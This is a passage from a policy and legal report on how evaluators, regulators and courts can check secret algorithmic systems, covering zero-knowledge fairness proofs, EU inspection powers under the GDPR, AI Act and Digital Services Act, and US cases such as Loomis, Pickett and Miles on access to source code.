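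A cryptographic commitment is a simpler way to fix the version and needs no special chip. The developer combines the model file with a secret random number, computes a fingerprint of the two, and publishes it. Nobody can work out the model from the fingerprint, and the developer cannot later produce a different model that matches it. If a dispute arises, the developer can show the file and the random number to an inspector, who recomputes the fingerprint and compares it with the published one. The commitment should also cover the cut-offs, filters and hidden instructions, or the developer could change the system's behavior without changing the model file.

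### A fairness proof step by step

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince anyone that a committed model has a stated property while revealing nothing else about the model. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on a model's unfairness from its weights and summary statistics about the people it scores. This is faster than proving that the model produced each of thousands of test results correctly and then comparing the groups.

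Suppose a hiring tool adds 0.5 times an applicant's test result to 0.3 times the applicant's experience, both on standardized scales. Men average 0.1 higher than women on the test and 0.4 higher on experience. The gap between the groups' average scores is

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.17

The calculation needs the weights and the group averages but no individual applicant's record. A proof built on it would take five steps:

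1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, 0.5 and 0.3.
2. The developer and the evaluator agree on the group averages and on the claim, for example that the gap is below 0.20.
3. The developer calculates the gap privately.
4. The developer's software converts the calculation into a set of equations that hold only if every step is correct and the weights match the commitment. It then produces a short proof that the equations hold.
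5. The evaluator's software checks the proof and accepts or rejects it.

The evaluator learns that the gap is below 0.20 but does not learn the exact gap or the weights. The chance that a false claim passes is negligible if the cryptography is sound.

The gap is harder to calculate for neural networks because they do not simply add up their inputs. Zhang and colleagues instead derive an upper limit on the gap, based partly on the most that each layer can stretch its input. The true gap may be well below this limit, so the method can fail to prove that a fair model is fair. A missing proof is therefore weak evidence of unfairness.

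The system produced a proof for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier methods could handle only models with hundreds or thousands of parameters. A 47-million-parameter network is large enough for many hiring or lending tools, but the smallest language model in the lie-detection experiments by Goyal and colleagues is about 500 times larger. Bicakci judged in April 2026 that zero-knowledge proofs still required too much computation for language models with tens of billions of parameters, and recommended sealed hardware for them.

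The greatest weakness is in the step where the two sides agree on the averages. Suppose the figures came from a national survey, but among the people who apply to this employer, men average 1.0 higher on experience. The same weights then produce a gap of

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.35

The proof is still mathematically valid, but it describes the wrong applicants. The cryptography cannot detect this, so the evaluator needs to choose the data or check their source.

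The developer can also prove a claim about the wrong measure of fairness. A small gap between average scores does not guarantee similar selection rates, because the groups' scores may be distributed differently around the cut-off. It is even weaker evidence of whether the tool rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. A developer that can choose among several measures can prove its claim on the one where its model does best.

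A proof about a committed model also does not show that the employer uses that model. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) addresses this with a system that ties each answer a customer receives to the committed model and later checks a sample of those answers for fairness. The system works with networks of tens of millions of parameters. An employer could still ignore the tool's answer or give the tool false information about an applicant.

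These methods work for properties that someone can write as a formula. Nobody has a formula for "contains no dangerous hidden behavior", so an evaluator looking for such behavior still has to explore the model, by agreement with the developer or under a legal power to inspect it.

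## Inspection by a regulator, judge or approved researcher

Some officials and researchers can examine a system whether or not its owner agrees. They work under a duty of secrecy, so the affected party or the public receives their conclusion but does not see the secret material. European Union law provides four such routes.

| Law | Who examines | Which systems | What outsiders can receive |
|---|---|---|---|
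| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A data protection authority or a court | Systems that make automated decisions about individuals | An explanation of one person's result |
| AI Act, Article 74 | A national market surveillance authority | High-risk systems, such as hiring tools | The authority's findings |
| AI Act, Article 92 | The European Commission's AI Office, or experts it appoints | General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots | The office's findings |
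| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | A researcher whom a national regulator has approved | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Published research |

### A refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, set out the individual's rights in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. CK asked Dun & Bradstreet for the reasons. The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them.

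The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to answer CK. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from adding to what it had already told her. It had given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this did not let her understand how the company had arrived at the score. The court said Dun & Bradstreet should at least have explained properly why it could not say more.

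That ruling became final, but CK still had to get someone to enforce it. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, refused on the ground that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although the company had supplied nothing further since the ruling. CK challenged the city's refusal in the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. The expert listed four things:

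1. The personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex.
2. The mathematical formula behind the score.
3. The value the company gave her on each factor.
4. The intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also said that, for CK to be able to check the answer, Dun & Bradstreet would have to supply a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court had good reason to want a check, because the information CK had received showed very good credit standing, while the assessment actually used had led to her rejection. The court asked the CJEU how much the GDPR required.

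### What counts as an explanation

The CJEU held in February 2025 that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain, concisely and in easily understood terms, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can contest the decision. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation meets that standard. The complexity of a system does not excuse the company from explaining it. The judges suggested it could be enough to tell the person how much a change in their data would have changed the result.

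Suppose a scoring company awards points for four factors, and a phone company refuses anyone with fewer than 60 points. An applicant gets 22 points for payment history, 16 for income, 10 for existing debts and 4 for one year at her current address, a total of 52. Three years at the address would have earned her 13 points instead of 4, for a total of 61. If the company tells her that two more years at her address would have changed the result, she can check whether it has the right moving date, or argue that the factor is unfair to people who have just moved for work. A statement that the company weighed her data equally would not let her do either.

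Competitors can also learn from an explanation like this. If the score is a sum of points, a rival that pooled a few dozen explanations could reconstruct much of the points table. This would work much less well on a model in which each factor's effect depends on all the others.

The ruling has two drawbacks for testers. The explanation has to suit a layperson, so it may leave out what an expert would need to reproduce the score. Testers also cannot tell from an accurate explanation of one refusal whether the system rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, because that comparison requires results from many people.

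The CJEU also did not adopt the expert's list. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to verify it herself, and the CJEU answered only that the explanation must describe what the company actually did. Dun & Bradstreet would therefore have to explain the difference between the favourable result it had reported and the one that led to the refusal. Whether CK could also see other people's scores depended on the separate question of who decides what stays secret.

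### Who decides what stays secret

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court inspects the material privately, which is called in camera review. It then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the affected party may see.

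Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law forbids such a rule because access and secrecy must be balanced case by case. It also repeated the GDPR preamble's principle that protecting secrets should not lead to "a refusal to provide all information". The authority or court can order partial disclosure, such as the value of each factor for CK but not the formula.

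Under the CJEU's ruling, a company that claims secrecy must show the material to a neutral decision-maker, who can see whether it is a valuable method or an ordinary list of factors. This makes an unfounded claim riskier. Requesters in US states with a trade secret privilege are worse off, because they must first show a specific need for the material, often without knowing what it contains.

The procedure is slow, however. The CJEU ruled more than five years after the Austrian court's 2019 decision. The CJEU does not decide the dispute itself, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), so the case returned to Vienna. Few people would pursue a refused €10 contract that far. But the ruling also binds other national courts that face the same question, so later applicants should not have to argue it from the beginning.

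National authorities can also impose fines for poor explanations. In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for not properly explaining to customers, when they asked, why its software had rejected their credit card applications despite their good credit. Because the fine was for failing to explain, it gives little guidance on how much a company with a genuine secret may withhold.

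The right covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to add a token human reviewer. An earlier CJEU ruling, *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), limits that tactic in credit scoring. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the ruling treats the score itself as an automated decision if a lender or other business "draws strongly" on it. CK could therefore demand an explanation from the scoring company even though the phone company had made the final refusal. The AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk systems, even if those decisions are not fully automated.

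The GDPR right may also apply to online platforms. In September 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*. The guidelines leave open the possibility that a recommender system, which chooses what each user sees, makes a "decision" in this sense, particularly when the consequences for the person can be serious. On that reading, a user might be able to demand an explanation from a jobs platform whose software had stopped showing her suitable vacancies.

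### Inspection under the AI Act

A regulator can investigate questions that no single applicant could answer, such as whether a hiring tool works equally well for everyone. The EU's 2024 AI Act gives this task to national market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale comply with the law. Providers of high-risk systems must give these authorities access to the technical documentation the Act requires them to keep and to the datasets they used for training and testing. The authority can examine the data remotely where appropriate, so the provider need not always hand over a copy.

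Access to source code is harder to obtain. Under *Article 74* of the Act, the authority must make a reasoned request and meet two conditions:

1. It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
2. It has exhausted the tests and checks that it can run with the provider's data and documents, or those checks have proved insufficient.

This order suits most fairness questions, but it can delay the search for a hidden rule or filter. The authority does not have to try every possible test first. It is enough that the tests it tried were insufficient, though a provider could dispute that.

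Article 74 mentions code and datasets but not weights. An authority that needs to examine a model's internals would have to argue that its general powers to demand information cover them, and a provider might resist.

Article 78 requires authorities, and anyone else who helps apply the Act, to protect trade secrets and source code. They may request only strictly necessary data, must secure what they receive, and must delete it once they no longer need it. These duties address much of the owner's fear of leaks, but an authority that inspects many companies is a more valuable target for thieves than any single evaluator.

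Industry groups have nevertheless objected to the source code provision. While the EU was revising the Act, DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) listed source code access among the obligations that legislators should make more proportionate. The two conditions already make access to code a last resort, which weakens that complaint.

The larger problem at present is that the duties inspectors would enforce do not apply yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 74* gives August 2, 2026 as the date the inspection power began to apply, but the political deal behind the EU's July 2026 amendment to the Act postponed those duties. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to hiring tools and other high-risk uses, and from August 2, 2028 to AI safety components in products that have their own EU safety rules.

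An authority that demanded a hiring tool's code today would therefore struggle to meet the first condition, because the requirements it would check the tool against do not yet bind the provider. The Act as passed in 2024 also largely exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties began, unless their design later changes significantly, so a company that keeps selling an old tool unchanged may escape inspection for years.

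Some countries also lack the institutions to carry out inspections. The preamble of the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists the delay in setting up national governance among the reasons for changing the Act. The extra time may help authorities hire people who can test a model, but the Act cannot guarantee that governments will pay for them.

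### Evaluation of general-purpose models

The AI Office inspects general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model when the information it has requested from the developer is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The office can demand access, including to source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. Because the power covers the model itself, the office has a better argument for examining weights than a national authority has under Article 74.

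The office can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation, which partly makes up for its shortage of staff. This could give third-party evaluators the legal backing that METR and Redwood Research lacked when they investigated the Hugging Face breach on OpenAI's terms. Experts working under Article 92 would rely on the Commission's demand for access, and a developer that refused could be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

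This power has also applied since August 2026, and the postponement for high-risk systems does not affect it. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act's duties.

The Act does not cover every model that might cause harm. It excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a system or model on the market or into service, according to Osborne Clarke's annotated text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A developer could argue that this exclusion covers an internal model like the one behind the Hugging Face breach, although an inspector might answer that the company had put it into service for its own staff.

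### Approved researchers on large platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires services such as TikTok and Google Search to explain their algorithms to regulators. It also allows independent researchers to do some of the inspection. Under Article 40, researchers can apply directly to a platform for public data, or ask a national regulator to approve them as "vetted researchers" so that they can obtain non-public data. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, gives personalised recommendation histories and internal documentation as examples of non-public data.

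*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, lists what applicants must show. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure and confidential. The data they request must be necessary and proportionate. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or the spread of illegal content, and they must publish the results free of charge.

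Using that guide and Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a law firm's account of the Irish procedure, a researcher can expect these steps:

1. The researcher applies to the regulator at home or to the one in the country where the platform is based. A home regulator gives only a preliminary view.
2. The regulator in the platform's country decides whether to approve the researcher.
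3. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data.
4. The platform may ask for changes to the request within 15 days, and the two sides may go to mediation.
5. The platform gives access on agreed terms, and the regulator can withdraw that access if the researcher stops meeting the conditions.

Trade secrets matter most at the fourth step. A platform can ask for changes if it does not have the data, or if access would create a significant risk to the security of its service or to confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must propose another way to provide the data, or other data sufficient for the research, and cannot simply refuse. For example, if a researcher asked for the formula that ranks political videos, the platform might offer to run the researcher's test inputs on its own servers and return the rankings. A platform that believes the researcher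 is entitled to nothing can challenge the request under Irish law, though Matheson warns that the deadlines are tight.

### The first applications

The detailed rules took effect on October 29, 2025. By May 19, 2026, regulators had received 49 applications (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). An EU official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). Regulators had still not approved any application for non-public data by mid-September, according to a conference talk by the researcher Katrin Weller (summarized in Bruns, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research*, 2026).

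*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes an unsuccessful application for data to study how paid political content spread on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar asked for posts that TikTok's existing research tools did not reliably supply, and for non-public material, including content that users had reported and the internal guidelines for moderators. They applied on October 28, 2025, the day the application portal opened, and the Irish regulator refused them on February 19, 2026, about 80 working days later.

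The application failed five of the seven criteria. The Irish regulator found that the team had not justified the data and time periods it wanted, or shown that it could meet the security and confidentiality requirements. The researchers worked full time at two universities but could not prove their status, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. They had applied through the Dutch regulator and expected Dutch administrative law to apply, but the Dutch regulator's opinion did not bind the Irish one. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and advise applicants to treat the request as a legal procedure and get help from their university's lawyers and security staff.

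TikTok did not have to raise trade secrets in this case because the application failed before the regulator sent the company a request. Regulators had approved nobody by mid-September, so the trade secret objection was still untested at that point. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Such fines may deter platforms from obstructing approved researchers, but they don't speed up a regulator's review.

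Much of that work falls on Ireland because so many large technology companies have their European headquarters there. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán (2025), was responsible for 15 of the 25 services that the Commission had then designated. Researchers who want to compare platforms must also apply separately for each one. They need to know what data to ask for, but Weller called the data catalogues that platforms have to publish highly superficial.

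The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act on August 31, 2026. OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the extra obligations, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the chatbot's search function will then be subject to risk assessments, independent audits and data access. A researcher could ask how ChatGPT chooses its sources for questions about an election. It is less clear whether the same route covers conversations in which ChatGPT does not search the web.

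Article 40 would not have helped CK or the Houston teachers, because credit-scoring companies and school software vendors do not run very large platforms. Even when researchers get access, their work may be hard for others to check. Goanta and Iamnitchi point out that a contract with the platform may prevent researchers from showing the data to peer reviewers.

### Contesting a conclusion reached in private

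An inspector bound to secrecy is less likely than a rival's expert to leak a secret, and can often demand more than a company would agree to show an evaluator. But an affected party who has not seen the evidence cannot point out the inspector's mistakes. When the City of Vienna concluded that Dun & Bradstreet had explained enough to CK, she could challenge that conclusion because she had the company's explanation and could show how little it contained. If the city had based its decision on a file she could not see, she would have had much less basis for a challenge.

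The EU's trade secrets directive partly solves this problem in lawsuits over stolen secrets, because the restricted circle must include someone from each side. The Vienna court asked what rights an affected party should have if only the authority or court sees the material. The CJEU referred to the right to an effective remedy but did not list what the party is entitled to. The party can use that right to argue for seeing more, but national judges will have to decide how much it requires.

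An affected party can reduce the disadvantage by asking for specific tests before the inspection begins. CK could ask the authority to recalculate her score from her own record, find which changes would have reversed the refusal, and confirm that the formula was the one in use on the day of the decision. The authority could publish all three results without publishing the formula.

The authority could also use other people's scores, as the Vienna court's expert proposed, without showing them to CK. Suppose it draws 300 scores at random, recalculates each with the formula the company disclosed to it, and finds no mismatch. It can then say with 95 percent confidence that the formula gives a different result in no more than about 1 percent of cases. CK cannot repeat the calculation, but if the authority describes the test instead of reporting only that the company complied with the law, she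 can question how it drew the sample and whether the sample included applicants like her.

The inspector may still overlook a test that someone working for the person challenging the system would have thought of. Appointing a neutral expert, as the Vienna court did, adds technical skill, but the expert works for the court. In the United States, a party to a lawsuit can instead ask the judge to let its own expert examine the system.

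## Asking a court to order access

A judge can order the owner of a secret system, or the party that relies on it, to let the other side's expert examine it. American judges have often been reluctant to order this. Much of the debate about their reluctance goes back to a case in which the defendant asked to be resentenced but did not ask for the system's code.

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with scores from COMPAS, which put Loomis at high risk of reoffending on all three of its scales. The judge cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record when he ruled out probation. The sentences added up to six years of confinement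 and five of supervision.

Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, treats the way the program weighs its factors as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he therefore could not check the scores, and that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information. In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the justices refused him a new sentencing hearing. They held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score without violating due process, within these limits:

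1. The score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is.
2. It may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision.
3. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.
4. The background report must carry written warnings, including one that the owner has invoked secrecy to withhold how the program weighs its factors.

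The justices reasoned that Loomis could see his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, such as his 12 earlier arrests, and could correct any mistakes. This review protects against wrong inputs but not a faulty calculation. If the program had counted each arrest twice, a correct answer of 12 would still have produced a wrong score, and Loomis could not have found out.

*Loomis* is a weaker precedent for secrecy than its reputation suggests. The court did not decide whether a defendant who asks for the code can have it, and the trial judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. The justices also knew little about the program. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that they had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS works and got few answers, yet the court had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe. According to SCOTUSblog's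 *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it.

### The steps of a request

Someone who wants to examine a system should ask for specific material, and should ask before the judge relies on the system's output. The request usually goes through four steps:

1. The requester shows that the material is relevant to something the court has to decide.
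2. The owner, or the side resisting disclosure, shows good cause to keep it secret.
3. The requester shows a particularized need, meaning a reason specific to this case.
4. The requester offers terms that would protect the secret, and the judge decides who may see what.

In federal civil cases, Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets each side obtain information that is relevant, proportionate to the case and not privileged. Under Rule 26(c), if the owner of a trade secret shows good cause, a judge can order that it "not be revealed or be revealed only in a specified way". The judge can therefore let a few named experts see the material instead of refusing access.

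Criminal defendants usually have fewer ways to get information than civil litigants. In federal court they can inspect items that the government holds and that are material to preparing a defense. They need a subpoena for anything that only the vendor has, and they can rarely question its engineers under oath before trial. In a passage that Boing Boing (2018) reproduces, Rebecca Wexler argues that applying the same evidence rules to civil and criminal procedures produces different results. A privilege may block a defendant's only source of information when a civil litigant would still have others.

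*Brady v. Maryland*, a 1963 US Supreme Court decision, requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that favors the defendant if it is material to guilt or punishment, even if they withheld it in good faith. Opponents in civil cases have no such duty. The duty extends to evidence that discredits a prosecution witness. It could cover a face search that ranked somebody else as the closest match, but probably not a bug that only the vendor's programmers know about, because prosecutors cannot disclose what neither they nor the police know.

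### The test in *State v. Pickett*

New Jersey gives criminal defendants broad access to relevant evidence, so its courts have had to decide what happens when that evidence is a trade secret. In April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett nearby and found a revolver and a ski mask along his route. Ordinary DNA analysis tied him to the mask, but the DNA from the revolver did not meet the criteria for that analysis.

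The state sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose program TrueAllele interprets small or mixed samples. It calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are if the suspect contributed DNA with how probable they are if an unrelated person did. TrueAllele linked Pickett to the revolver. Before a jury could hear this evidence, a judge had to decide at a hearing whether scientists generally accept the method. Pickett asked for the source code so that his expert could challenge the program at that hearing, but the judge refused.

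In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division overturned that refusal. Cybergenetics easily met the owner's burden because it had guarded the code closely and had competitors who would value it. The burden then shifted to Pickett to show a particularized need, which the judges assessed using four factors.

The court first considered whether there was a rational basis for ordering disclosure, including expert support. Pickett's expert, the systems engineer Nathaniel Adams, had reviewed the code of two similar programs, both of which turned out to contain errors. He submitted a 24-page declaration on what he wanted to examine and why. Cybergenetics, the program's developer, relied on 36 validation studies, but only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and its co-founder, Mark Perlin, was an author on six of those. The studies tested the program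 on DNA samples but did not examine whether its code correctly carried out the published method.

Eighteen courts had already refused to order an independent review of TrueAllele's code. The New Jersey judges called these rulings a "house of cards", finding that the courts had relied largely on Perlin's testimony and the same studies, and that later decisions had repeated an early Pennsylvania ruling without further scrutiny.

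The next factor was how specific the request was. Pickett asked for the version Cybergenetics had used in his case, its third-party components, its bug reports and records of how the company had developed and tested it. The version mattered because, as the nonprofit Upturn told the court, it was newer than every validation study the state cited.

"Hiding the source code is not the answer," the judges wrote, and they ordered disclosure under a protective order to guard the company's secrets. Both sides had already accepted that a protective order of some kind would work and were arguing about the terms of the inspection.

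Finally, the judges considered anything else particular to the case, and pointed to the difficulty of checking a likelihood ratio. A laboratory can compare a breathalyzer's reading with a blood test, but no measurement gives the true likelihood ratio for a DNA sample. They concluded that examining the code was the closest substitute. They overstated the problem a little, because a laboratory can run many samples with known contributors and count how often the program gives high ratios to people who did not contribute. But this test measures average performance and could miss an error that affects only samples like Pickett's.

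The holding applies when a prosecution expert relies on new DNA software and the court holds a hearing on whether the evidence is reliable enough for trial. It does not settle what a defendant can demand when the police use a tool only to find a suspect.

### Two face searches in Jersey City

In *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), detectives investigating a robbery had used facial recognition to identify a suspect. With an expert's help, Arteaga listed thirteen items he needed, including the source code. The New Jersey Appellate Division ordered the state to produce all of them, which gave other defendants a list they could use in their own requests.

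Tybear Miles's lawyer copied it word for word. The state had charged Miles with murdering Ahmad McPherson, who died after a shooting on a Jersey City street on June 5, 2021. No camera recorded the shooting, and no witness identified Miles as the gunman. An informant who had not seen the shooting watched footage recorded about two blocks away, identified two men by the nicknames "Fat Daddy" and "Parkz", and gave police their Instagram names. An officer ran Fat Daddy's profile photograph through a facial recognition system, which listed Miles among the possible matches. The informant later identified a police photograph of Miles as Fat Daddy.

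The state gave the defense the results of two searches, each with ten candidates. Miles ranked eighth in one, and five different photographs of him took the first five places in the other. The record contains no explanation for the difference, and the state police said they had no record of a request in the case. A place on such a list may mean very little. Michael King, a biometrics expert, told the court that these systems find similarities, not matches, and that police may set a low threshold so that the list is always full.

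Miles's sister and a former girlfriend also placed him nearby by identifying him in images from about ninety minutes before the shooting. But police interviewed them only after the face search, and Miles disputes that officers would have reached them without it.

The trial judge ordered the state to produce all thirteen items. On appeal, the state argued that the search was only an investigative lead, which it would not use at trial. The state's association of police chiefs, NJSACOP (2025), objected to giving up the source code of a tool that had played "only a minimal role". The New Jersey Office of the Public Defender (2025) argued that a trial could not be fair without any information about the technology.

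In *State v. Tybear Miles* (June 2026), the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously gave each side part of what it wanted. It rejected a "rigid thirteen-item checklist" and told judges to look at the facts of each case. Here, the state must produce information that identifies the tools and shows how the police used them, but it does not yet have to produce anything proprietary. The court did not rule separately on every item, so a few entries in this table follow from its general description.

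| Item on Arteaga's list | Position in Miles's case |
|---|---|
| 1. Software name, maker, version and year | Due now |
| 2. Source code | Must wait |
| 3. Facial measurements the system uses, and their weights | Must wait if proprietary |
| 4. Error rates and how the maker calculated them | Public documents due now |
| 5. Results in tests by NIST, the federal standards agency | Due now |
| 6. Original photograph that police submitted | Due now |
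| 7. Edited copies of that photograph | Due now |
| 8. Matching database photograph, with its rank or score | Partly provided |
| 9. Explanation of the ranks or scores | Due now |
| 10. Full list of candidates | Partly provided |
| 11. Size, sources and management of the database | Basic information due now |
| 12. Analyst's report and notes | Due now |
| 13. Analyst's name and training | Due now |

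The State of New Jersey (2026) said in a brief that it had already provided the Instagram photograph. Edited copies matter because sharpening or altering a photograph can change who appears on the list.

The justices thought Miles could use this information to challenge the identifications, question the quality of the investigation, or suggest that somebody else was the killer. If Fat Daddy was really one of the people who ranked above Miles, the police pursued the wrong man, although resembling an Instagram photograph is not evidence of murder.

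The justices put off disclosure of the source code because the trial judge had ordered it without asking whether Miles had a particularized need for the code. Unlike Arteaga, Miles had no expert declaration explaining why the defense needed it. His lawyer also told the justices, "I don't know that the source code is totally relevant to me." Miles can ask again when the record is fuller. If the state fails to produce what it must disclose now, the trial judge will choose the remedy.

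The holding applies to the facts of Miles's case, although the justices added that such basic information will usually be the minimum for a fair trial. The privacy group EPIC, which filed a brief supporting disclosure, describes the decision more broadly in *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use in Criminal Cases* (2026), saying that the state must disclose any use of the technology in criminal cases.

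### Showing a need for something unseen

A defendant has to explain why he needs the code before he can find out what is wrong with it. Wexler makes the same point in *Law Enforcement Privilege*, writing "You can't question a secret you haven't been told" about a separate rule that protects police methods.

The judges in the New Jersey cases did not require defendants to prove an error to get access. Pickett and Arteaga each succeeded with an expert's account of what the defense needed to examine and why. But in *State v. Ghigliotty* (2020), the Appellate Division cancelled an order for the algorithms of a ballistics-imaging device because nothing in the record explained why the defendant needed them. To show that need, an expert can point to faults in similar systems, a version that nobody has validated, or a result that the available information does not explain.

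Miles already has a result of that kind. His rank may differ between the two searches because the police used a different photograph, database or version. The items due now should show whether they did. If those items don't explain the difference, his expert will have a specific reason to look inside the system.

Even then, source code may be the wrong thing to ask for, because the similarity score a trained model gives two faces depends largely on its weights. Arteaga's expert wanted to understand the model, its training data and how well it performs on different classes of people. Miles might learn more from being allowed to rerun the search with other photographs than from reading the code.

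Working in stages takes time and money. Five years passed between the shooting and the ruling, and Miles was in custody when the public defender filed its brief in December 2025. A defendant who cannot pay an expert will also struggle to produce the kind of declaration that persuaded the judges in *Pickett* and *Arteaga*. In camera review by the judge is a poor substitute because the code can be too long for one person to read. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines, and Perlin estimated that one person would need about eight and a half years to read them.

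### When the lawsuit is about the code

Need is easier to show when the dispute is mainly about what the software does. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Must Provide ‘Just Walk Out’ Source Code in Privacy Suit* (2026) describes a class action over Just Walk Out, a system that charges shoppers without a cashier or self-checkout machine. The plaintiffs say Amazon collected customers' biometric information without first meeting the requirements of Illinois privacy law. Amazon denies that it collects biometric identifiers in its grocery stores. The plaintiffs argued that the code was central to testing that denial. In March 2026, a federal court rejected Amazon's objection and ordered it to hand over some of the code.

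Amazon is also a party to the case and holds the code, whereas New Jersey's prosecutors may have to get it from a vendor. A suit over a hiring tool, such as *Mobley v. Workday*, falls between the two because applicants can often show unequal outcomes from the tool's decisions alone.

One order against Amazon does not show that civil judges generally grant more access than criminal judges, but the judges in *Pickett* cited several civil cases in which courts had ordered disclosure of source code under protective orders. Such cases include disputes between direct competitors. It is hard to see why a company's rival in a dispute about money should get better access than a defendant in a murder case.

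### Whether criminal courts should recognize the privilege

In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, Wexler argues that criminal courts should not recognize any trade secret privilege. She says that a privilege in criminal cases has no sound historical basis, harms defendants, is unnecessary to protect owners, and gives them more protection than trade secret law does.

In *Questioning Trade Secret Privileges in Criminal Cases*, Samuelson (2017) points out that judges created the trade secret privilege in most states and can therefore correct it. In New Jersey, a statute creates the privilege but makes an exception where secrecy would conceal fraud or "otherwise work injustice". A bill introduced in Congress in 2021 would have abolished the privilege in criminal cases in US courts.

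Abolishing the trade secret privilege would change little in New Jersey, where a particularized need already overrides it. Miles would still have to show that the code is relevant, and his own lawyer doubted that it was. Abolition would matter more in New York, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Washington, where courts have denied defendants source code because of the privilege, according to ABA Journal's *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice*, which cites Wexler's research.

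Vendors reply that disclosure threatens the income that funds new tools. Perlin told the New Jersey court that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that anyone who obtained his company's code could sell it to them. In 2012 a Pennsylvania appeals court accepted a version of this argument, writing that it "would not be possible to market TrueAllele if it were available for free". But letting one expert examine the code under a court order is very different from giving the program away.

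*Trade Secrecy and Innovation in Forensic Technology* (Siems, Strandburg and Vincent, 2022) examined the vendors' argument through a case study of the market for DNA software like TrueAllele. It found that crime laboratories mainly want tools whose results courts will admit, and that judges tend to admit what other judges have admitted. When an Ohio county decided to buy TrueAllele in 2015, its meeting agenda listed as "a great advantage" that the laboratory would not need to go through an admissibility hearing. A competitor that copied the code would not gain TrueAllele's record of being admitted in court. It would also need its own validation studies, and copyright would stop it from reusing the code as written.

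Several free, open-source programs can analyze mixed DNA, but Siems and colleagues found only one state, Colorado, that had made considerable use of one, and it later adopted a commercial product. This suggests that customers pay mainly for something other than the code.

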